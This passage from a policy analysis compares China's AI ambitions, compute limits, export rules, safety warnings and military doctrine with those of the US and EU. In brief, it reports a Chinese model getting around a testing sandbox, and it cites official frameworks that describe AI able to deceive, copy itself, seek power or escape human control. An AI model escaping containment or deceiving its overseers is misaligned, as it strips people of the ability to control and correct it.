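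Qian wrote in 2026 that Chinese laboratories were doing work close to recursive self-improvement without using the term. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, for example, used the language of AI Plus to describe its research on a system that it said had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The term has since gained acceptance. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others, published a road map to "genuine recursive self-improvement", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

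The researchers describe five stages of AI self-improvement. In the first, an AI carries out improvements that people have designed. Next it chooses how to upgrade itself. Later it decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after release, and in the last stage it improves the methods of improvement. The gains must also pass to successor models, so a chatbot that corrects one answer does not qualify as self-improving. The researchers expect self-improvement to be easier in software engineering than in robotics and give no timetable.

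This weakens the link that Hannas and Chang draw between everyday applications and AGI, at least for the companies. DeepSeek's plan doesn't depend on robots in car factories, though AI Plus may still bring it customers.

### What the state gives the companies

The state has put some capital into the leading companies, but its part can be small, as it was in DeepSeek's first funding round. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to Sinocism (2026). Liang contributed 20 billion and the national AI fund 1 billion, which buys roughly a quarter of 1% of the company at the price the investors paid. South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* reports that Liang led the round and kept control of the company's direction. Earlier speculation was that the state's chip fund would lead it.

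In the transcript, Liang says the government "won't give me a single cent". If he meant grants, this is compatible with the fund's investment. Graylin says DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on the expectation of long-run state support, so state backing may be worth more to the company than the sum the fund invested.

Local governments offer companies cheap premises and computing power, along with access to city and provincial leaders. People in the industry often call this access the most valuable part. Governments also want shares in start-ups, but those planning to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers and regulators may distrust a state-owned business.

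Contracts matter less for DeepSeek than the rush to adopt its models in 2025 suggested. The company earns money when customers use its models on DeepSeek's servers. Because R1 is open-weight, a city government could install it on the government's own servers, which brought DeepSeek no income.

The state's greatest power over the companies is deciding which imported chips they may use and whether foreigners may acquire them. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review led by the NDRC, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

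The state did not give DeepSeek its goal. Liang was already pursuing AGI in 2024, when his hedge fund was still paying for everything.

### How far behind the American companies they are

A common measure of the gap is how many months it takes for a Chinese model to become about as good as the best American one. Liang put this lag at six to 18 months and blamed a lack of computing power, not of talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. In September Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought American companies were "several months ahead". These estimates only narrow the lag in late 2026 to roughly between several months and a year and a half.

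Neither man tied his figure to a particular benchmark, and Liang had a reason to stress the shortage of computing power because he was raising money to buy more. Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead, because companies hold back some of their best work. Anthropic, for instance, released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations.

Training compute gives a firmer number, though it does not measure how well a model works. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶.

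The gap could widen if recursive self-improvement works, because a company with more chips can run more experiments. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic says Mythos is getting closer to recursive self-improvement. Eric Xu is the chairman of Huawei, which sells the chips Chinese laboratories would need to build faster. He thinks they should do so because they cannot yet perceive the risks that American laboratories report, according to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026).

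### Training with too few good chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China since 2022. Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, and practitioners at the Shanghai conference described its chips as roughly two generations behind. Developers therefore still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners outside China. Those who use Huawei's chips need engineers to adapt their models.

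Huawei also can't make enough chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. According to the transcript, Liang said that four Huawei chips match one from Nvidia. OKdiario's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships* points out that he gave no benchmark for this comparison. He estimated that a model with 800 billion active parameters would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series. Huawei has apparently allocated 16,000 of the 950 chips to DeepSeek, 8% of that estimate.

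Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 system links 8,192 chips in a single cluster. This helps train models but does less to lower the cost of answering users' queries.

Chinese companies also design models to use less computing power. A "mixture of experts" model contains many specialised parts and uses only a few at a time. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion, or about 5.5%, for each token. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips to train V3 would have cost $5.58 million, not counting earlier research.

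High-quality labelled data costs as much in China as in the United States, according to Liang, so DeepSeek labels the cheaper kinds first, and half its core researchers do this work. He also wants many people to think about continual learning, because early research on it needs ideas more than chips. Some companies also get round the controls. According to the leaked minutes, Liang said DeepSeek can acquire some "noncompliant chips".

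Scattered data centres make the shortage worse. When thousands of chips train one model, each works on part of the calculation, and they must constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Ten data centres with 1,000 chips each may therefore be much worse at training a frontier model than one centre with 10,000, though they can answer questions for as many users.

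### What 2,185 EFLOPS means

At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing capacity", according to an industry ministry official quoted by Xinhua. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals the rated speed of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

The official did not say whether it does. Many chips perform about twice as many 8-bit calculations as 16-bit ones, so the same hardware can produce very different totals depending on which type is counted. The figure also leaves out which chips China has, how heavily they are used and how well they are connected. An idle chip in a half-empty data centre counts as much as one in a large training cluster.

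A rough calculation shows how little the total says about training. The capacity a training run needs is

capacity = total operations ÷ (seconds × share of rated speed achieved)

Suppose a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of China's largest, lasts 90 days on chips that achieve 40% of their rated speed:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (7.8 million × 0.4) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁸ per second, or 6.4 EFLOPS

That is about 0.3% of the official total. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 32 EFLOPS, or 1.5% of the total. Chongqing alone reports 30 EFLOPS, nominally almost enough for such a run. China is therefore limited more by the small number of good chips that companies can use together, and by competing demand from people who use AI every day, than by its total computing power.

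The government's nationwide computing network places many new data centres in inland provinces and connects them to users elsewhere. More than 70 major "computing corridors" now connect to the network's hubs. These links suit work that can wait or be split into separate jobs. They help less with training one model across distant cities, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly.

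### Chan's three signs at the end of 2026

In February 2026, Chan saw no sign that Beijing was hurrying to import Nvidia chips, taking over companies' computing power, or closing open models. All three have since changed to some degree.

**Nvidia imports.** In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200 chips for training. The total might be below 200,000, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running their models. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts told the South China Morning Post the aim was temporary relief and self-sufficiency remained the priority. The first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences are understood to let each company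 buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. By Chan's test, Beijing is still not racing. But it let in some of the chips for training, which suggests it cares about frontier models. Chinese companies can also still train these models on chips that stay abroad.

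**Central control of computing.** The Chinese state has been trying to pool computing power for AI training for several years. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a MERICS paper for a 2023 conference, described one such effort, a network under the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory. The network has since grown, and the data-centre plan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026 would give state-owned companies a larger role. But Alibaba and Tencent still run their own data centres and buy their own chips. They and ByteDance have ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia card, worth over $35 billion at list price.

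Liang complains that China has far too many companies building foundation models, which spreads resources thinly, while the United States has perhaps three. He expects low profits to reduce China's number to three or four. A government in a hurry would have reason to force mergers or give the chips to one or two laboratories, but Beijing has largely left consolidation to the market.

**Open weights.** Policy has changed most in this area. On 16 October, after the summer's reports of possible export limits, the commerce and science ministries published draft rules. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, already exceed the parameter threshold.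 The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also reports a condition about training on "important data", a broad category of information that could harm national security or the economy if leaked.

The draft would not ban open models. It exempts technology already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. It is less clear what a company would have to do before publishing the weights of a new model above the limits. The interim registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

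Companies have become more careful in the meantime. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons, since the heads of other laboratories told Graylin in July that its more closed approach was a business decision.

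The commerce ministry says the draft rules are needed because attackers could use AI against critical infrastructure and because AI must stay under human control. ChinaTalk thinks they are also meant to protect intellectual property. Chan's third sign is now partly present, but it is hard to interpret because any of these motives would explain the rules even without a plan to win a race to AGI.

### Unable or unwilling?

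The Believer in ChinaTalk's 2025 debate argued that China would build giant training clusters if it had the chips. This is plausible for the companies, because they train abroad, order whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell them and pay high prices on the unofficial market. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) there by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

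The argument is weaker for the government. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are rated at a combined 600 EFLOPS or so in 16-bit calculations. On the assumptions above, they could do 18 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each five times as large as any known Chinese run. Shortages of electricity and buildings might prevent companies from using all the chips at the same time. But Beijing could let in many more chips than it has, so its caution is at least partly a choice.

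That choice does not prove a lack of interest in AGI, because a government that expected a long race would also want to protect its chipmakers. Large chip imports would take customers from Huawei while it needs them to improve its products. The stockpile is strong evidence that Beijing is not rushing to build AGI, though it is weak evidence of what Beijing will want in 2035.

Several things could help to separate the explanations:

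| What to watch | If Beijing wants to race but can't | If it gives AGI a low priority | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 imports | It admits as many as companies can use | It restricts them even for training | Small numbers, for training |
| New Chinese chips | Most go into large training clusters | Most serve users and industry | Beijing favours them for running models |
| Huawei's allocations | Laboratories pursuing AGI come first | Large customers come first | DeepSeek receives fewer than the big internet companies |
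| Training abroad | The state pays for it or arranges it | Companies arrange it for themselves | Companies use foreign partners |

The evidence in the last column mostly favours low priority, but some of it has other explanations. Huawei may simply sell to its largest customers, and Liang says DeepSeek needs the chips less than its competitors because it has other sources. Beijing may prefer Chinese chips for running models because they are not yet good enough for much else.

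Once Chinese chips are good and plentiful, how they are used will be the best test of whether China is racing to build AGI, because Beijing could then support large-scale training without depending on the United States. According to projections in the US Congress, a Chinese equivalent of the H200 will arrive in 2028. If companies had many such chips and the government still directed most of them to hospitals, factories and chatbots, a shortage would no longer explain why there was no such race.

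## What Chinese leaders say about the dangers and military uses of advanced AI

Since 2024, Chinese officials have warned more and more directly that AI might escape human control. Besides addressing safety, the warnings suggest what Beijing believes is possible, because a government that plans for an AI that seeks power presumably thinks somebody could build one. But officials seldom make clear whether they expect a danger within five years or only can't rule it out.

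### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

China's internet regulator oversees the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to risks and countermeasures published each September since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how its wording has changed. In the first version, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with people for control. In 2025 they added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to the start of this sequence. They also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

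The 2026 version followed on 14 September. According to a Wall Street Journal story in Mint (2026), the drafters noted that AI was increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive. Existing models can already do some of this, so the regulator was describing current capabilities as well as hypothetical ones.

The framework gives no date for a leap in intelligence, but since 2025 the regulator has treated one as something to prepare for. Officials would have had little reason to add this possibility if they thought AGI was a fantasy. But regulators are supposed to imagine what might go wrong, and this one doesn't decide which research the state funds.

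Officials also use "loss of control" in a narrower sense. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. In this sense, an agent that deletes a company's files by mistake is out of control, even though it isn't competing with humanity for power. Simply counting the phrase in Chinese documents will therefore overstate how much officials worry about superintelligence.

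The rules are also mild given the size of the danger. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but the government has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has called for. The problem affects Chinese models as well as American ones. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

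### Xi and his security minister

In July 2026, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In the same speech, he urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI, which the Wall Street Journal took as criticism of American chip controls. Moneycontrol reported that he repeated the point about human control at the White House in September, calling it a responsibility of the two leading AI powers.

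Now that Xi uses the phrase, other officials can safely repeat it, so it will probably spread through Chinese documents whatever their authors think. The phrase is little evidence of how capable he expects AI to become, because a leader can want human control over drones or the software that runs a power grid without having any view on AGI.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more specific in an article published on 13 September. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that he does not mention human extinction. The first of his six risks is to "political security", meaning the party's hold on power. Chen warns that hostile forces could use AI models outside China's control to spread false messages, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which draws on Newsweek. The other risks include attacks on infrastructure, theft of sensitive data, foreign limits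 on technology exports and the use of AI in war. Chen names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical systems.

Most of these dangers are things that people, especially foreign adversaries, might do with AI. China can reduce the danger from a rival with better AI by improving its own, but more capable Chinese models would add to any danger from AI itself. Chen called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and described it as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, so his article is an argument for developing AI faster.

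Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He also said that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and that the United States should keep its limits on chip exports. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fear-mongering". A commentary in the state-run Global Times, *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, accepted that the risks were real but accused American companies of using them to keep out competitors. Beijing had reason to reject Amodei's proposal whatever it thought of the danger, because he also wanted to deny China the best chips.

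### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi* (求是), the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an author signing as Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that there may even be major risks to human survival.

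The sentence comes last in a list of dangers that also includes deepfakes, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan introduces it with 更令人警惕的是 ("more alarming still"), and so treats this danger as the most serious.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also describes another reading, in which the essay gives the journal's own view, reflects no change in policy and contains no call to slow down.

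The two readings are compatible, because Sheehan's is about the words and the other is about what follows from them. The words were not entirely new, since the commentary on the regulator's website had already mentioned risks to human survival. In an interview with People's Daily (2026) early in the year, Zeng Yi, the scientist who works on brain-inspired AI, had also warned that careless competition over superintelligence could lead humanity into a danger it would never recover from. He said he would rather go slightly slower and make AI safe, which is more than Qing Yuan asks for. But Zeng was a named scientist giving his own opinion, while *Qiushi* published the warning in an essay explaining Xi's July speech.

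Qing Yuan's proposals support the more cautious reading. Qing Yuan wants innovation and risk control to advance together, with room for industry to experiment, and calls for safety "red lines" without saying where they should be. Countries would begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. An author who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would be unlikely to leave the most dangerous subjects until last, though starting with easier subjects may also be realistic diplomacy.

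The essay also has a diplomatic purpose. Qing Yuan criticises "individual countries" for their export controls, complains that a few developed countries have 87% of the world's large models, and promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai in 2026. A danger that no country can handle alone is a good argument for such a body, though Qing Yuan may also believe the danger is real.

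The context suggests that 智能爆发 means runaway self-improvement, though some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", a period of very rapid progress. Qing Yuan describes AI as capable of "autonomous iteration" and says that advanced agents already show signs of continuing self-evolution, which makes their limits hard to predict. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the part of the essay containing the warning as a separate article, so its editors evidently did not regard the sentence as a slip.

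### A general AI law

China has so far regulated AI with separate rules for particular uses, such as generative AI and agents. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

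A model's life cycle includes training, when it could become dangerous before any customer uses it. If the standards let regulators stop a training run, they would be better evidence of official fear than any essay, because stopping a run could slow China in its competition with the United States. Standards mainly about unlawful content or faulty products would be consistent with a government mainly concerned with making AI reliable enough for wide use.

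### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi and Trump discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua published China's record of the meeting in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The fullest American account comes from what Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told journalists afterwards, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

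| Subject | China's record | Trump and Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and control | Xi says both countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control | The two leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" |
| Military decisions | No mention | Humans must always be involved, and AI must not be autonomous in major military actions |
| Regulation | No mention | Both leaders want "moderate regulations" |
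| Competition in AI | No mention | The United States must stay ahead |

Xinhua attributes the sentence on human control to Xi, while Bessent describes a commitment by both leaders. Until Beijing confirms the military commitment, Bessent's account is weak evidence of what Xi thinks about AI in war, though China may have accepted the commitment and left it out of a short summary. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted shortly after the meeting that the White House had not yet released its own record. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

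Bessent also left unclear which decisions need human involvement. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but then ruled out autonomy only for major actions. A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but might not count as a major action under the second.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. The White House said in September that Xi had agreed to the term, but this doesn't mean that he endorsed superintelligence in the usual sense. In its English report on the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua still called the technology artificial intelligence.

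### The armed forces

Chinese military writers describe "intelligentised" warfare (智能化战争) as the stage after mechanised war, with its tanks and aircraft, and "informatised" war, which depends on sensors and networks. In this new stage, AI would help guide weapons, analyse intelligence and advise commanders. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised’ warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) reports that the military passages of the 15th Five-Year Plan give priority to this transition, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networks. An army can use all of these without AGI, so the doctrine resembles a military version of AI Plus.

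*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily* in January 2025, is the best-known Chinese military text on AGI. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, work at the National Defense University, which trains the military's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the armed forces' first large-scale computer wargaming system.

Rong and Hu reject the idea that AI only improves existing weapons. They object to the word 赋能 ("enable"), which the State Council used seven months later in its AI Plus opinions. They argue that AGI would be different because it would accelerate science as well as react faster than people. Its better predictions could prevent wars that begin with a misjudgement of the enemy's strength. But commanders might become overconfident, and if AGI made attack much easier than defence, the safest course would be to strike first.

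Rong and Hu also see a dilemma in using AGI as a deterrent. It frightens an enemy less if people keep the authority to fire, but handing over that authority lets a machine decide who lives and dies. They conclude that AI must remain under human control and in line with human values, and that China should study AGI and prepare for an enemy to use it in a surprise attack. They don't propose a programme to build AGI.

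The translator argues in notes to the English version that Rong and Hu clearly mean AGI in the ambitious sense, because they write out 通用人工智能 once and then use the English abbreviation. The editor's introduction supports this reading, since it describes AGI as a match for human intelligence. But Rong and Hu also call large language models a representative form of AGI and expect AGI to make cheap weapons widely available. They use the term both for a future machine that people may be unable to supervise and for improved versions of existing systems.

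The article appeared on page seven of *PLA Daily*, in a long-running column in the discussion section, and such articles don't set doctrine. The paper's editors check articles against military and party positions, so officers are evidently allowed to discuss AGI in public. The translator found no follow-up to the article. In 2025 and 2026, Chinese military writing about AI turned to practical matters such as procurement, the use of DeepSeek's models, and links with command and surveillance systems.

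Very little is publicly known about what Chinese defence laboratories are researching. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing to AGI, acknowledges that he had no view into the defence sector. A secret military attempt to build AGI with very large language models would need many scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so people who map data centres might notice it, but a small team working on brain-inspired AI could go unnoticed for years.

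### Fear and catching up

The warnings are evidence against the view that Chinese officials dismiss powerful AI as a Silicon Valley fantasy, which is one version of the argument that Beijing puts application first. They are weaker evidence against Chan's version, which is about timing and priorities. They also give little support to Johnson's idea of a single state project to reach AGI, because officials can fear superintelligence without wanting to build it.

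In interviews published in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan says that Americans fit every new result into a story about approaching AGI, while China's political leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. In his view, they can therefore worry about a model that escapes a sandbox and still focus on applying AI, without reorganising the economy around AGI. He also says that AI is now by far the technology they care about most.

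Some of the people building Chinese models seem less worried than those writing in *Qiushi*. Engineers told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat felt distant because they were still months or more behind American laboratories. Zilan Qian suggested that American researchers may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese developers should become more worried as their models improve.

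Beijing's reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws automatically, is more revealing than any of the warnings. According to the Wall Street Journal, Beijing responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match the model. Zhipu said in August that it had done so. The state wanted this specific frontier capability quickly because an American company already had it, which is closer to racing than anything in AI Plus. Beijing might react the same way to a convincing demonstration of AGI, even if it had never planned to get there first, but Chinese companies would then need far more computing power than they have now.

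## How China's approach compares with those of the United States and Europe

Much of the apparent difference between the American and Chinese approaches to AI disappears when one compares the two governments, or the two countries' companies. People often compare American companies with the Chinese government instead. The companies talk about AGI and the government talks about factories and hospitals, so the two countries appear to have different goals.

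### What Washington has adopted

The heads of American AI companies expect AGI soon. Costigan notes in the DigiChina collection that Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in January 2026 that an equivalent of AGI would arrive within 12 to 24 months. A month later, OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "a near-term thing". Such forecasts affect markets but don't commit the US government to anything.

The main federal policy document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which has no section on AGI. The White House argues that slow uptake, especially in large, established organisations, holds AI back more than any shortage of models. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision. It also wants a "try-first" culture, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025). Most of this could also fit China's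 AI Plus policy.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and scientists in one research system. ExecutiveGov reports that the system will produce scientific models and support robotic laboratories. Experimental results would feed back into the AI, much as factory results would in the loop described by Zhipu's chief executive.

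Chris Wright, the energy secretary, mentioned the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme when he introduced the mission, but its funding is much more modest. The government has announced more than $5 billion for it, according to a White House statement quoted by the Azerbaijani news site 1news.az. Four American companies planned to spend about 130 times as much on AI in 2026 alone.

Private companies pay for most of the American AI build-out and choose its goals. Brookings cites a projection that US spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. The government mainly tries to remove obstacles. One of three AI orders that Trump signed in July 2025 was intended to speed up data-centre construction, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. The private spending is only partly a bet on AGI, because the same data centres also serve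 paying customers.

Export controls are the part of American policy most closely tied to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that the Biden administration reportedly designed them partly to stay ahead of China in developing AGI. They found that the Trump administration in 2025 was more sceptical about AGI and more interested in keeping American technology dominant worldwide. The Trump administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

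In 2026 the Commerce Department also issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The rule could matter more than the H200 sales. Chinese developers train their best models largely on chips abroad, so if the rule works, it will hurt the companies pursuing AGI more than it hurts a maker of hospital software.

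### "Super intelligence" in official language

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The order, published in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in an existing law. That law's definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so the new term includes ordinary software such as film recommendation systems.

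Trump explained the change differently, saying "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that only Congress can put a new definition into law, and that the White House doesn't have to publish the proposal.

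Foreign readers now have the same trouble interpreting American documents that Americans have with 通用人工智能. The Chinese term can have either of two technical meanings, while "super intelligence" in American documents is mostly branding. An analyst in Beijing who counted its uses would conclude that Washington had made it a national goal.

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on controls and audits for frontier models. On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that the force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead and will consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman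 of the Federal Trade Commission.

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Trump had not said what powers the force would have. Clayton spoke of AI as a race, which Chinese leaders do less often, but he didn't say that the race was to build AGI.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

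In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its top recommendation. MeriTalk reported that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The commission wanted Congress to allow long-term contracts and wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX" rating, which would put them ahead of other defence orders.

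The proposal drew immediate criticism, including from the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, who called the evidence for it "threadbare". That criticism has held up well about China, since the Chinese state has still shown no sign of a comparable programme. But the commission could have argued for an American programme even without a Chinese one, because a country might want AGI for its own sake.

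Thirteen months later, in the defence act of December 2025, Congress required an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) had reported the requirement from the draft. Under the final text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter, study where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act, many meant to speed up its adoption.

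The American law and China's Five-Year Plan therefore treat AGI similarly. Congress wants officials to study it, and Chinese planners want researchers to explore paths to it. China has gone further by supporting institutes whose declared purpose is to build AGI.

The commission's own priorities have also shifted. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists the commission's main proposals of 2025, which include a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 but no AGI programme. One proposal, on advanced technology including AI, is classified and may include such a programme. In 2026, less than two years after calling for a race to AGI, the commission published papers on Chinese industrial data and open models and warned that the United States might fall behind in putting robots to work. Its vice-chair, Michael Kuiken, saw a significant gap between the two countries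 in the use of embodied AI, according to Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD'yi geride bırakıyor!*.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union is best known for regulating AI, but it also plans to build very large computing centres. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion from public and private sources, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. These would add to 19 smaller "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that help start-ups and researchers to train models. The Commission puts investment in supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. Like the announced sizes of China's guidance funds, the €200 billion is a target that depends on contributions from others.

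In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the European Commission justified the AI gigafactories partly by saying that the next frontier models would move towards AGI. A month later its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026.

By some of the tests that analysts apply to China, the EU would look more interested in AGI than China does. ChinaTalk's Skeptic thought clusters of 1,024 processors were too small for a government that believed in AGI, and the European Commission wants clusters 100 times as large. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the EU is racing to build AGI. A passing mention of AGI and a plan for a large data centre are weak evidence of any government's intentions.

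The EU promotes adoption through its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, which draws about €1 billion from existing programmes. The strategy covers ten industries and the public sector, encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, and turns regional innovation hubs into centres that help small firms. Like China, the EU has set a target. It aims for at least 75% of companies to use AI, cloud computing or the analysis of large datasets by 2030. A company that only rents cloud storage might count, so this goal has much the same weakness as AI Plus's 90% target.

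The AI Act applies in stages. Its bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because technical standards were late.

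European lawmakers avoided the dispute over terminology by defining a general-purpose model in the AI Act as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This is close to the modest sense of 通用人工智能. The Act imposes extra safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese training runs have used about twice that, so the developers would have to meet these duties to offer the resulting models in Europe.

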